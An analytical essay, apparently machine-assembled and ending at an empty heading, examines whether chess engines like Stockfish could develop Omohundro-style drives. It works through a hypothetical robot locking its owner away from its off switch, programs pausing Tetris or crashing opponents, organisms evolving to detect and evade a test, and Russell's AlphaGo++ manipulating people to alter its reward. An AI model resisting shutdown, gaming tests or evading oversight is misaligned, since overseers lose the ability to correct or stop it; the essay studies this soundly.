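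The procedure also keeps some chess knowledge out of Stockfish. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum post, gives a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human player can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White. A commenter explained that such positions are rare and code to recognize them hasn't added enough strength in the test games to justify the complexity. A machine that wanted to understand chess perfectly might disagree with leaving that code out, but Stockfish has no part in the decision.

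Fishtest favours whatever wins games, so a version that used more threads than its user had allowed would probably do well in testing. This pressure might eventually produce something like a drive, but a developer would first have to write such a change, and the others would have to overlook it when they read the code.

Stockfish learns a little while it plays. During a search it records which moves have worked well in similar positions, and uses these records to decide which moves to examine first. It also records how far the network's estimates have differed from the results of deeper search, and corrects later estimates accordingly. This is probably the closest it comes to self-improvement. When the GUI signals a new game, Stockfish resets these records to their starting values. Engines that learn by playing against themselves, such as AlphaZero, improve much more, but they do so in training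 runs that people set up.

Stockfish 19, the current version, wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against version 18. In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice, swapping colours. Stockfish's developers consider its rating on the human scale almost impossible to measure, because someone would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it. Other programs can still beat it from unbalanced openings. In the Top Chess Engine Championship final that ended in April 2026, a development version won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against the engine Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*.

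### Where the drives would have to be

Omohundro also predicted that a machine would protect its goal, so the chess robot would object even to a few games of checkers. Stockfish has a setting that tests this prediction fairly directly, because users who want a fair game can make it play badly. The program then finds at least four good moves where possible, adds to each move's score a partly random bonus that favours weaker moves, and plays the move with the highest total. It searches as usual but often plays a worse move than the best one it found.

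The neural network is the only component that nobody can check by reading it, because it consists of values produced by training rather than instructions. It takes a chess position and returns a score, so even if its values encoded a drive, they could only lead Stockfish to prefer one legal move to another.

| Predicted drive | Where it would have to appear | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | The handling of "stop" and "quit", and the scores in the search | One line of code halts the search for both commands. No position gets a lower score because of a possible shutdown. |
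| Gain resources | The Threads and Hash settings | The user chooses both. The search has no option to change them. |
| Copy itself | The code that starts threads or saves files | Stockfish runs as many parallel searches as the user has requested. It saves a copy of its network when somebody enters the command to export it. |
| Protect its goal | The evaluation, and the settings that weaken play | Developers replace the network whenever a better one passes the tests. On request, Stockfish deliberately plays weaker moves. |
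| Improve itself | The records it keeps during play, and its own program code | The records help with the current game, and Stockfish clears them before a new one. People write and test all changes to the code. |

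## What the machine can do: moves, an arm and side effects

The chess robot that locked its owner out had two options, to leave the switch alone or to block it. If we remove the second option, the robot has nothing left to compare. It may still correctly predict that it has an even chance of being switched off permanently tonight, and that it would then miss out on 900 wins, but it can't act on this prediction.

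The same is true of a robot with a thousand options, so long as none of them affects the switch. Its expected wins from an action a are

EU(a) = expected wins today, given a + P(still on tomorrow, given a) × 900

If the probability is 0.5 whatever the robot does, the second term adds 450 to every option, so the ranking depends only on today's wins. The robot will then play exactly as it would without a switch.

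In the 2013 version of the argument, Omohundro expected the robot to break into computers, rob banks, hire chess tutors, harden its body against damage and keep copies of its data in several places. None of these is a chess move, so somebody would have to build a machine that can do them, or at least learn to.

### An arm adds motion but no new choices

A body alone may not be enough to make a chess robot behave as the argument predicts, even though an arm that can lift a bishop might also be able to hold a door shut. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a cheap, 3D-printed arm with five joints and a gripper, whose task is to move a chess king from one square to another. A neural network takes a person's instruction, such as "Move the king from e4 to a5", and images from two cameras, and turns them into positions for the joints. The researchers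 trained the network to imitate a human operator. After training on simulated examples and 128 real ones, the arm succeeded in 18 of 25 trials. They also built a version that plays full games with all the pieces, though only as a demonstration.

Suppose somebody connects an arm like this to Stockfish. Stockfish selects a knight move from g1 to f3, and the arm moves the knight. The search still selects from the same 20 opening moves and scores them by the positions they lead to. The arm can make many other motions, some of which might well cover a switch at the edge of the table. But the arm's network produces motions that resemble the operator's, and no part of the machine compares these motions by how much chess they would lead to.

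To get Omohundro's robot, a designer would have to let the part that maximizes wins choose the arm's motions directly. Holding the door shut would then be an option, along with an enormous number of useless ones. Kripner and Straka's network plans 50 steps at a time, with six numbers for each step, or 300 numbers in all. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position. A search like Stockfish's could not cope with that many options. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep the choice of chess move separate from the arm's motion, whether or not they have thought about off switches.

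### The robot that broke a child's finger

A chess robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at the Moscow Open on 19 July 2022. According to The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022), the robot had just taken one of the boy's pieces, and he replied before the arm had finished its move. The arm pinched his finger for several seconds, until four adults freed him. He played the next day and finished the tournament in a plaster cast. The Moscow Chess Federation had rented the robot, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident, according to Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022).

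Some coverage made this sound like aggression. The Irish Times wrote that the boy's quick replies had apparently unsettled the robot, and a commentator in Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* wondered half-jokingly whether the robot resented being stuck with chess. The commentary also quotes Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor who had read accounts of the accident. Calo thought the robot was reaching for a piece and got the boy's hand instead, and that its programmers should have made it able to tell a thumb from a pawn.

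Calo's explanation seems much more likely, because breaking the boy's finger didn't help the robot win. The robot had reportedly played three matches that day already, and it could play several at once, so it had plenty of chances to attack people if that was part of how it played. If the suppliers added a sensor that stopped the arm whenever a hand was over the board, we would expect that to prevent such injuries, whereas a robot with a drive to injure its opponents would look for a way around the sensor.

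The accident does illustrate Omohundro's point that a machine can be dangerous simply because its designers left something out. Nothing in the robot's software seems to have counted against closing the gripper on a finger. But the harm didn't help the robot reach its goal, unlike the harm Omohundro predicted.

### Is a short list of outputs what makes engines safe?

Readers argued about chess engines in early online discussions of the 2008 paper. One commenter said that the paper's argument is false of chess programs and would be false even if they had infinite computing power. Another replied that the main trouble with chess programs is their limited range of sensors and actuators, the parts a machine uses to take in information and to act. This second commenter suggested that people might supply the missing actions, because they would probably end up releasing a superintelligent chess program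 from its "chess universe" if one existed.

The unsigned Utrecht blog post of December 2018 holds that a program lacks outside actions by definition, because its goal has no meaning outside its search space. Responsible Intelligent Systems applied this to programs based on hand-written rules, neural networks and evolutionary techniques.

This is right about what Stockfish can choose. The post is less convincing when it says that adding outside actions begs the question, because people widen the search space for reasons unrelated to Omohundro's argument. For example, they give a language-model agent a command line so it can get work done. It may be true, as the post suggests, that nobody could describe a completely general search space, but the chess robot needs only one extra option, such as locking a door.

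The argument from definition also has a gap, because the designers decide which outputs a program can choose from but not everything those outputs will cause. This makes the post's inclusion of evolutionary techniques a mistake.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a more practical version of the argument in a reply to the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals*. According to the reply, chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, not because they aren't pursuing goals. If a system has few possible outputs, people can generate them all in advance and check whether any are dangerous. A general system has far too many possible outputs for anyone to do this.

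We can count the moves a chess engine can send. Each consists of a starting square, a destination square and, if a pawn promotes, the new piece. A queen or a knight could travel between 1,792 pairs of squares on an empty board, and these pairs cover the moves of every other piece too. There are another 176 ways to promote a pawn. That makes 1,968 possible moves, none of which refers to an off switch.

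The original post's objection is that the number of outputs is the wrong criterion. On this view, a language model could learn to play chess well without acquiring any desire to win, because the training wouldn't reward one. This could be true without refuting the MIRI argument, because having few outputs can be enough to make a system safe even if some systems with many outputs are also safe.

I would worry more about the check itself, which works only if the person doing it knows what each output will cause.

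The Moscow robot's capture would have looked harmless on the list of 1,968 moves. The arm caused the injury, and an arm has something like 10³⁰⁰ possible outputs, too many to check one by one.

### Barriers as problems to solve

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro considered whether designers could stop a system from improving itself by putting operating-system barriers around its code. He answered that an intelligent machine "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". If the designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to run the changed computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that instead.

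This is plausible for a machine that plans over a wide range of actions. Suppose the owner of the chess robot takes the lock off the door. The robot can still push a table against it, which might take as long as two games instead of one. It would lose 1.8 expected wins by doing so and still gain 450. To make the robot leave the switch alone, the owner would have to find and remove every way of blocking it that loses the robot fewer than 450 expected wins.

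Stockfish looks for ways around barriers on the chessboard. If pawns shut in its rook, it tries exchanges and sacrifices that might open a line, because the pawns and the moves that could remove them are all in its search tree. The Threads setting, which limits how many processor threads Stockfish uses, is also a barrier to better play, but it isn't in the tree, so the search never looks for a way around it. Disconnecting the computer from the internet doesn't change the tree either, but it would immediately block an agent that needed to download a file.

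A planner can work around a barrier only if it already represents the barrier and some action that might get past it. Systems that don't plan can sometimes get past a barrier without representing it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, gives several examples from *evolutionary algorithms*, which make random changes to a population of designs, test the results and copy the designs that score best. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily. The algorithm found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper's fingers open, and the arm picked the box up. The algorithm had no representation of a disabled gripper, but it tried many motions and kept those that moved the box to new places.

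In another case, the researcher Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it. He then made the test look like the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms now did these tasks only part of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards.

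Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking the copying rates along each organism's line of descent. This is slight evidence against Omohundro's claim that keeping the systems he described from improving themselves is "a hopeless task", though those systems were far more capable than Ofria's organisms.

### The program that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy wrote the best-known game program that found an unexpected way not to lose, which he designed to play old Nintendo games. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents it jokingly, but the program is real.

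Murphy first played each game briefly himself. His software recorded his button presses and the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, and looked for combinations of bytes whose values tended to go up as he played. In many games, the score or level number rises when the player is doing well. The program then tried to make the same values go up. It kept a stock of 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting up to about 13 seconds, and tried them out in an emulator, a program that reproduces the console exactly. It committed to the next sixth of a second of play that led to the best results, then repeated the process.

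The program was terrible at Tetris. It stacked the pieces as fast as it could, probably because each one earned a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

The program could pause the game, although nobody had programmed pausing as a strategy. The start button pauses the game, and Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus while recording the inputs from which the program assembled its futures. The emulator also reproduced what happens after a pause. According to Murphy, a paused game probably looked like modest progress because a few values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept going up.

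In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program used the pause button more cleverly. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it discarded one set of futures after another. When it found a good one, it resumed the game and killed three monsters. Pausing gave it more time to search, which is quite close to what Omohundro means by acquiring a resource.

These results support his claim that a simple objective can lead to behaviour nobody programmed. They also show how much that behaviour depends on the actions available to the program. Without the start button, it would have had to let the last piece fall. A chess engine has no such option. The rules of chess don't allow a player to pass, so an engine about to be checkmated must still return a legal move.

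Pausing Tetris kept the game from ending, but it did not prevent anyone from stopping the program. Murphy stopped the Bubble Bobble run because it was "getting pretty pausey" and he wanted to try other games. The emulator simulated a Nintendo console but not the computer it was running on, so the program could not find a way to keep Murphy from stopping it.

### Crashing the opponent

In the Tetris case, the search found the pause by simulating it, but a board-game program from 1997 found an effect that wasn't in any simulation.

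*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, held by students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. Most of the students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, and its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far from the centre. The network evolved to make such a move right away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

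A program that stores a square board at one byte per square needs 10 gigabytes of memory for a board 100,000 squares wide, and a typical computer in 1997 had less than a hundredth of that.

The network didn't need to represent its opponent's memory. Suppose an ordinary version of the network wins 40% of its matches, and a random change produces a version that opens with a distant move. This crashes 60% of its opponents. Against the rest it has wasted a turn, so it wins only 25% of those matches. Its overall result is

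0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

Selection on match results therefore favours the new version. A search program that works from the rules would reject the same move, because the rules don't cover memory. It would count only the wasted turn and compare 0.25 with 0.40. A deeper search or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the crash isn't in the search tree.

The network never left the search space its designer had given it, because the encoding allowed each distant move. The Utrecht post is therefore right that a program can't choose an action outside its search space, but wrong to conclude that the harmful tactics can't "come off the ground". The example is weaker evidence against the MIRI argument, because a program that can output any square on an infinite board doesn't have a small set of outputs, and a limit on the coordinates would have prevented the crashes.

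Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the effect of selection in a more controlled way in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They had a learning program predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction in any single round was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number had a side effect: it made the first number exactly zero in the next round, and so perfectly predictable.

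The program's score was its squared error. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error on the second number, but removes σ², the variance of the first number, from the error in the next round. The trick lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. Ordinary training did not produce the trick, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and predicting zero does that best. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, the programs often learned the trick, although the task and the measure of error stayed the same.

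In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was already present, but ordinary training hid it and the outer loop revealed it. Stockfish's incentive to use more threads is similarly hidden from its search, although Fishtest's matches could in principle reveal it.

Selection is also limited because a useful effect has to turn up by chance among the variations and change the results enough to stand out from the noise. Kripner and Straka trained their chess arm on its own attempts in simulation, using several methods that favour successful attempts, and found no measurable improvement.

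### A tree search that profits from using up memory

Something similar could in principle happen to a chess program. In an online discussion of whether powerful search is dangerous, one commenter described how a self-taught program like AlphaZero might come to shut down other programs on its computer:

1. The program stores its search tree in memory, and the tree grows as it searches.
2. If the computer runs out of memory, the operating system may kill another program to free some.
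3. The search can then use the freed memory to examine more positions, so the program plays better.
4. Training reinforces whatever led to the better results, including a habit of searching very widely early in the game.

At no point does the program need to represent the other programs or know that they exist.

The beginning of this is realistic. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, keeps its entire search tree in memory, according to the project's *Troubleshooting*. Each position takes roughly 250 to 350 bytes, so about 100 million positions fill 32 gigabytes of memory. When the memory runs out, Lc0 or other processes will crash, according to the project's *Memory issues*.

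The rest is speculative. It requires the crash to hit another program rather than the engine, the network to influence how widely the engine searches, and searches during training to run long enough for memory to matter. If every training search stops after a fixed number of positions, extra memory wins no extra games, so training has nothing to reinforce. The commenter also allowed that the benefit might be indistinguishable from noise during training.

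Another participant replied that the story depends on how an operating system manages memory, and that a programmer who thought of this could cap the program's memory use. Lc0 lets the user set such a cap in megabytes, and the search stops when it reaches it. The developers recommend setting the cap below the available memory, for example at 30,000 on a machine with 32,000 available, because the program's calculation of its own memory use isn't exact.

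A working cap is a good reply to the memory scenario. No version of the network can then gain anything by crashing other programs, so selection won't favour versions that do. Caps work less well as a general policy, because somebody has to think of each effect before capping it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a low-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson disabled components that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse. The circuit depended on a subtle electromagnetic influence between the parts, which a human designer probably wouldn't have known how to use or thought to rule out.

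Selection could produce a chess engine that resists shutdown only if some versions happened to send outputs that made a shutdown less likely, and scored better as a result. Chess moves give an engine very little opportunity to do this. An engine's output goes first to the GUI, and a move that crashed the GUI would only make Stockfish quit.

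## What the machine can predict: a world model that includes the switch

Stockfish's model of its world is probably more accurate than any robot's model of a room will ever be. The rules of chess determine which position follows from each move, so the program never mispredicts the result. The model is also very small. In Stockfish's 2025 source code, a position consists of the piece on each of the 64 squares, the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any square where a pawn can capture *en passant*, and the counters used to detect draws by repetition or the fifty-move rule. It also includes the number of half-moves played so far and whether the game is Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. The other entries, such as which pieces are giving check, can be computed from these.

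Nothing in a position represents the computer, the power supply, the operator or Stockfish itself. A position records whether White or Black is to move, but not which side, if either, Stockfish is playing.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes the same gap in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the former world Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its world consists of 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the code that decides whether it has won. Its model of the opponent is also crude, because it assumes perfect play. When AlphaGo calculates that the opponent can force a win, it picks its moves more or less at random, whereas a human player would set a trap and hope for a mistake.

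### Taking the switch out of the robot's model

The chess robot in the earlier calculation locked the door because its model contained three facts: the owner might press the switch, a locked door would keep the owner away from the switch, and a robot that is off wins no games. The table shows what the robot predicts when one of these facts is missing. As before, it wins 9 games a day, has 100 more days to play if it stays on, and loses 0.9 expected wins today by locking the door.

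| What the model contains | Predicted wins, door left alone | Predicted wins, door locked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 459 | 908.1 | Lock it |
| No switch | 909 | 908.1 | Leave it |
| The switch, but not the effect of the door | 459 | 458.1 | Leave it |
| The switch and the door, but not that being off ends the chess | 909 | 908.1 | Leave it |

If the model omits the switch or the effect of the door, the predicted q is 0. If it omits the fact that the robot can't play chess while off, the predicted V is 0. Either way, q × V is 0, and the robot predicts that locking the door would lose 0.9 wins. The owner is still just as likely to press the switch, so by leaving the door unlocked the robot gives up 449.1 expected wins without predicting any loss.

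The robot doesn't need to know much, however, because even a tiny predicted effect on the chance of a shutdown is enough. Suppose it has only noticed that shutdowns are 0.2 percentage points rarer on days when the door is locked, and assumes the locked door is the cause. Locking the door then seems to gain 1.8 wins and lose 0.9. The robot could decide to lock it without knowing what an owner is or why people switch machines off. It could also be wrong about which switch matters, and would lock the next room if it mistook the light switch there for its own off switch.

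Omohundro's point that a system may accept a new goal to avoid a shutdown also assumes that the system's world model includes the shutdown. Nobody can threaten Stockfish this way, because its model cannot represent a shutdown.

### A test for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for such cases that needs no numbers. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the variables in a decision problem, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. One variable represents the machine's decision, and one or more represent its utility. Arrows into the decision show what information the machine has when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

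The chess robot's diagram contains this chain:

lock the door or not → owner reaches the switch → robot is on tomorrow → games won

Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the games won, because locking the door takes time away from today's chess.

A machine has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can get more utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The robot's off switch lies on such a path, so the diagram allows an incentive to control it.

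The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive isolates the part of a decision's effect that goes through one variable. The robot's best choice is to lock the door, which gives 908.1 expected wins. If the robot still spent the time locking the door, but the owner had the same access to the switch as with the door open, the expected total would be 8.1 + 450 = 458.1 wins. The two totals differ, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the switch.

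Stockfish's decision is a chess move. The arrows run from the move to the next position, and then to the result of the game. The off switch can also affect the result, since Stockfish tends to play a worse move if the user stops the search early. But Stockfish fails the test because no arrow runs from the move to the switch.

Everitt and colleagues have a separate term, *value of control*, for what a machine would gain if it could set a variable directly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a forerunner of their paper, quotes an older definition of this value as the most that a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. Stockfish would play better chess if a wizard stopped the user from pressing the stop button, so the value of control is positive. Real programs have no such wizard, and the 2019 paper identifies incentives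 in order to predict behaviour, so it limits control incentives to variables that the agent can influence.

Chess moves can affect whether people close chess programs, since a user who is losing badly may get frustrated and quit. A complete diagram of the world would therefore have an arrow from Stockfish's move to the user's mood, and another from the user's mood to the off switch. If the objective also counted the games that a shutdown would prevent, the switch would pass the test.

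The answer depends on what the diagram represents. Stockfish's search compares moves using only its own model, which doesn't include users' moods, so a diagram of that model is the right one for predicting its move. A diagram for predicting what selection will favour should cover the real world, because selection can favour a program for effects that no part of the program represents, as it did with the tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents.

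The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't replace the comparison of q × V with c. It also doesn't show the direction of the incentive. A robot that expects a useful repair has a control incentive on the switch, but it gains by letting the owner reach it. The definition excludes side effects by design. If the robot locks the door only because a draught keeps knocking over the pieces, it keeps its owner away from the switch without any incentive to do so.

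The diagram shows designers where they can intervene. They can remove the arrow from the decision to the switch, for instance by putting the switch somewhere the robot can't affect, or they can change the objective. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but the system still has a reason to recommend posts that the user would like.

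### Knowledge that does not reach the choice

A machine can contain a lot of knowledge that has no effect on what it does. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a robot that moves forward, scans the area with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. If a grey projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot shoots the hologram every time and does not shoot the projector, although people who had watched it earlier would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

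Alexander then gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module and teaches it exactly how hologram projectors work. The robot keeps shooting the hologram, because its program still just finds something blue and fires at it. If somebody fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot shoots yellow things. The intelligent module may notice this and be horrified. We would expect a robot with a drive to protect its goal to stop the person from fitting the lens, but this robot does nothing to stop them. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

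Stockfish has a modest version of this separation. The clock affects how long it searches, but not how it scores moves. Connecting it to an encyclopedia that covers off switches would not change how it plays unless somebody also changed how the search scores moves.

Stockfish otherwise isn't much like Alexander's robot, because it compares the consequences of its moves. It is closer to a variant that Wei Dai suggested in the comments, a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and chooses the action that leaves the fewest blue cells. This robot is a real maximizer with a poor model, and Dai asked what it "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid. Another commenter answered that it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably doesn't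 correspond to any coherent goal in the real world. By the same reasoning, Stockfish's goal is to deliver checkmate on its internal board.

A bigger world model would not be enough to give Stockfish a reason to guard its switch. If engineers replaced the rules of chess in its search with a perfect simulation of the room, including the computer and the plug, its neural network could not score a room with a locked door, because it scores chess positions. The engineers would also have to supply a rule that converts states of the room into expected wins, as the figure of 900 later wins did for the chess robot.

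Knowledge of the switch affects behaviour only if it changes the predicted outcome of at least one action the machine is considering, the objective values that outcome differently from the alternative, and the machine chooses by these values. The module in Alexander's robot understands holograms, but it isn't connected to the laser.

### Could a machine discover the switch?

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said that virtually every system would have "a strong drive to model itself", because a system that plans to rewrite its own code must first understand that code. If so, the machine would add itself to its model without its designers having to put it there.

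A planner needs some model of itself before it can work out that a better one would be useful. The chess robot might calculate that an hour spent studying its own circuits would lead to more wins, but only if its model already included circuits that affect its play. Stockfish's model doesn't include them, so its search can't find this benefit at any depth. Omohundro explains why a machine with a rough self-model would improve it, but not how an engine would get one.

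Russell, who co-wrote the textbook in which a chess machine hijacks computing power, describes a different way a program could come to model the world outside its game. He imagines AlphaGo++, a more intelligent program that doubts whether the Go board is the whole world, because that theory leaves too much unexplained, such as what carries out the program's decisions and where the opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, AlphaGo++ works out the laws governing its computer and infers that somebody must have built it. It then places stones in patterns to communicate with the people outside, and eventually persuades them to change its reward signal so that it always gets the maximum. Russell's subject is tampering with rewards, but a model of the computer and the people around it could easily include the off switch.

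AlphaGo++ doesn't need an arm for any of this. It can still only place stones on a board, so the story challenges the idea that limiting a program to a short list of moves is enough to keep it safe. If people outside read the stones as messages, the effects of a move depend on what those people do next.

But the story assumes a machine that looks for explanations of whatever it observes. Russell acknowledges this by giving AlphaGo++ a design closer to what one might expect of human-level AI, which ordinary game programs don't have. Training rewarded AlphaGo for winning, and a theory of the computer would not have helped it choose better moves against a copy of itself. There was also little left to explain, since the rules predict the board exactly and a nearly identical opponent makes similar moves. Even MuZero, which learns its model instead of receiving the rules, learns a model of the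 game. So Russell's scenario gives us reason to worry about game-playing machines that try to explain everything they observe, but not about a faster Stockfish.

### What the 2008 argument left unstated

Omohundro's conclusion applied to "sufficiently powerful" systems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced that phrase with three conditions:

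1. *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
2. *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
3. *Strategic awareness*: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

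Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero as agentic planners, and Stockfish would presumably qualify for the same reasons. He doesn't require planners to maximize expected utility, so his version of the argument avoids the dispute about whether advanced machines would become the rational agents of economics textbooks. But he says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Stockfish likewise models only the chessboard, and being the best in the world at chess brings very little power, so agentic planning is the only one of his three conditions that it meets.

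Carlsmith also doubted that the self-driving cars of 2021 were strategically aware, though he said he hadn't investigated them. A self-driving car can do physical harm, and it has to predict what other road users will do. If he is right, a machine can have a body and a model of its surroundings without representing what it would gain from more control over those surroundings.

Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness is higher than the robot needs to meet. A strategically aware system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. The chess robot needs only the three facts about the switch, the door and the chess. It doesn't need advanced capability either, since locking a door is easy. Carlsmith included that condition to pick out systems whose power-seeking could threaten humanity. A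 machine without advanced capability could still resist shutdown, but its owner could probably get past the locked door with simple tools.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith made the conditions on planning more specific. Besides being able to plan, the system has to act on its plans in the case at hand and stick to them long enough to carry them out. A robot that locks the door in the morning and opens it at noon for some other reason hasn't protected itself. The system's search also has to include the plan that would give it power. Carlsmith points out that a system may understand the benefits of such a plan, and would prefer it if it considered it, but never consider it. A chess robot that only compared ways of playing chess could therefore know everything in the first row of the table and still leave the switch alone.

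Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and motivation, and that developers will probably build more agents that do, because the same abilities make an agent useful. A chess engine can play very well without any information about the computer it runs on. But an agent that spends a week on a coding project has to predict what its commands will do to the computers it uses, which may include the one that keeps it running.

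## What the objective covers: one move, one game or all future games

The chess robot locks the door because its objective counts every win in the 1,000 games it could still play. Having it count only the present game would do less to make it safe than a comparison with Stockfish might suggest. Stockfish works on one game at a time, and in a sense on one move at a time, but this short horizon may not fully explain why people can close it without resistance.

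### How many later games are enough

As before, the robot has a 0.5 chance of being off for good after tonight, and locking the door loses 0.9 expected wins. Suppose the designers limit the objective to the first n games after tonight. The robot wins 90% of its games, so V is 0.9n, and locking the door pays when

0.5 × 0.9n > 0.9

This holds whenever n is greater than 2.

| Later games that count | V | q × V | Net gain from locking the door | Choice |
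|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 449.1 | Lock it |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.6 | Lock it |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 0.45 | Lock it |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.45 | Leave it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | Leave it |

Cutting the number of later games from 1,000 to three removes 99.9% of the gain but doesn't change the robot's choice. Even one later game would be enough if the robot had a quicker way to block the switch, such as an electronic lock that took a few seconds.

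Designers could also shorten the horizon gradually, by making each game count slightly less than the one before. If each game counts 99% as much as the one before, the later games are together worth about 89 wins instead of 900, and the robot still locks the door. It stops locking the door only when each game counts less than two-thirds as much as the one before. At that rate, the tenth game from now is worth under 2% of a game played today.

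V is zero when the objective covers no later games. Once the robot has finished the only game that counts, every action has the same utility, including staying out of the owner's way.

### Switching the robot off in the middle of a game

Now suppose the robot's objective covers only the current game, and the owner walks towards the switch during play. The robot has a 0.9 chance of winning if play continues, and a 0.5 chance of being switched off before the end. It can prevent the shutdown, but this uses a little of its clock time and lowers its chance of winning by 0.01.

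What the robot does depends on how the objective scores an interrupted game. Let p be the chance of winning if play continues and s the score for an interruption. Then V is p − s, and blocking the switch pays when

q × (p − s) > c

If an interrupted game counts as not won, s is 0 and V is 0.9. The robot then blocks the switch, because the gain of 0.45 exceeds the loss of 0.01. It would still block the switch if doing so lowered the chance of a shutdown by only two percentage points.

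Other scoring rules give very different results. The table leaves out draws on the board, so p is the chance of a win.

| Score for an interrupted game | V when the robot is winning (p = 0.9) | V when it is losing (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as if not won | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, as if drawn | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| The robot's current chance of winning | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, a losing robot gains from a shutdown, so it has a reason to cause one. Similarly, a losing player might welcome a fire alarm if the organizers then declared the game a draw.

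An objective can also leave interrupted games out of the score. The robot then compares its options assuming that play continues, which gives 0.9 for leaving the switch alone and 0.89 for blocking it. V is zero again. Stockfish's evaluation, which has no score for a shutdown, works this way.

One way to leave out unfinished games is to score the robot on the percentage of finished games it wins, but this gives it a small incentive to get itself switched off whenever it is losing. Suppose it has won 90 of 100 finished games and has a 0.2 chance of winning the current one. If it plays on, its expected average is 90.2/101, or 89.3%. If somebody switches it off, the current game doesn't count and the average stays at 90%.

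Even an objective that covers a single move can leave an incentive to resist. If a full search would find a move with a 0.90 probability of winning, and a search cut short would find one with a 0.89 probability, V is 0.01 during the calculation and falls to zero once the machine has sent its move. The incentive is very weak and lasts a few seconds, but a machine that could block the switch without reducing its chance of winning would still do so.

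A shorter horizon therefore keeps V small, but whether V is zero in mid-game depends on the score for an interruption.

### Paying the robot for being off

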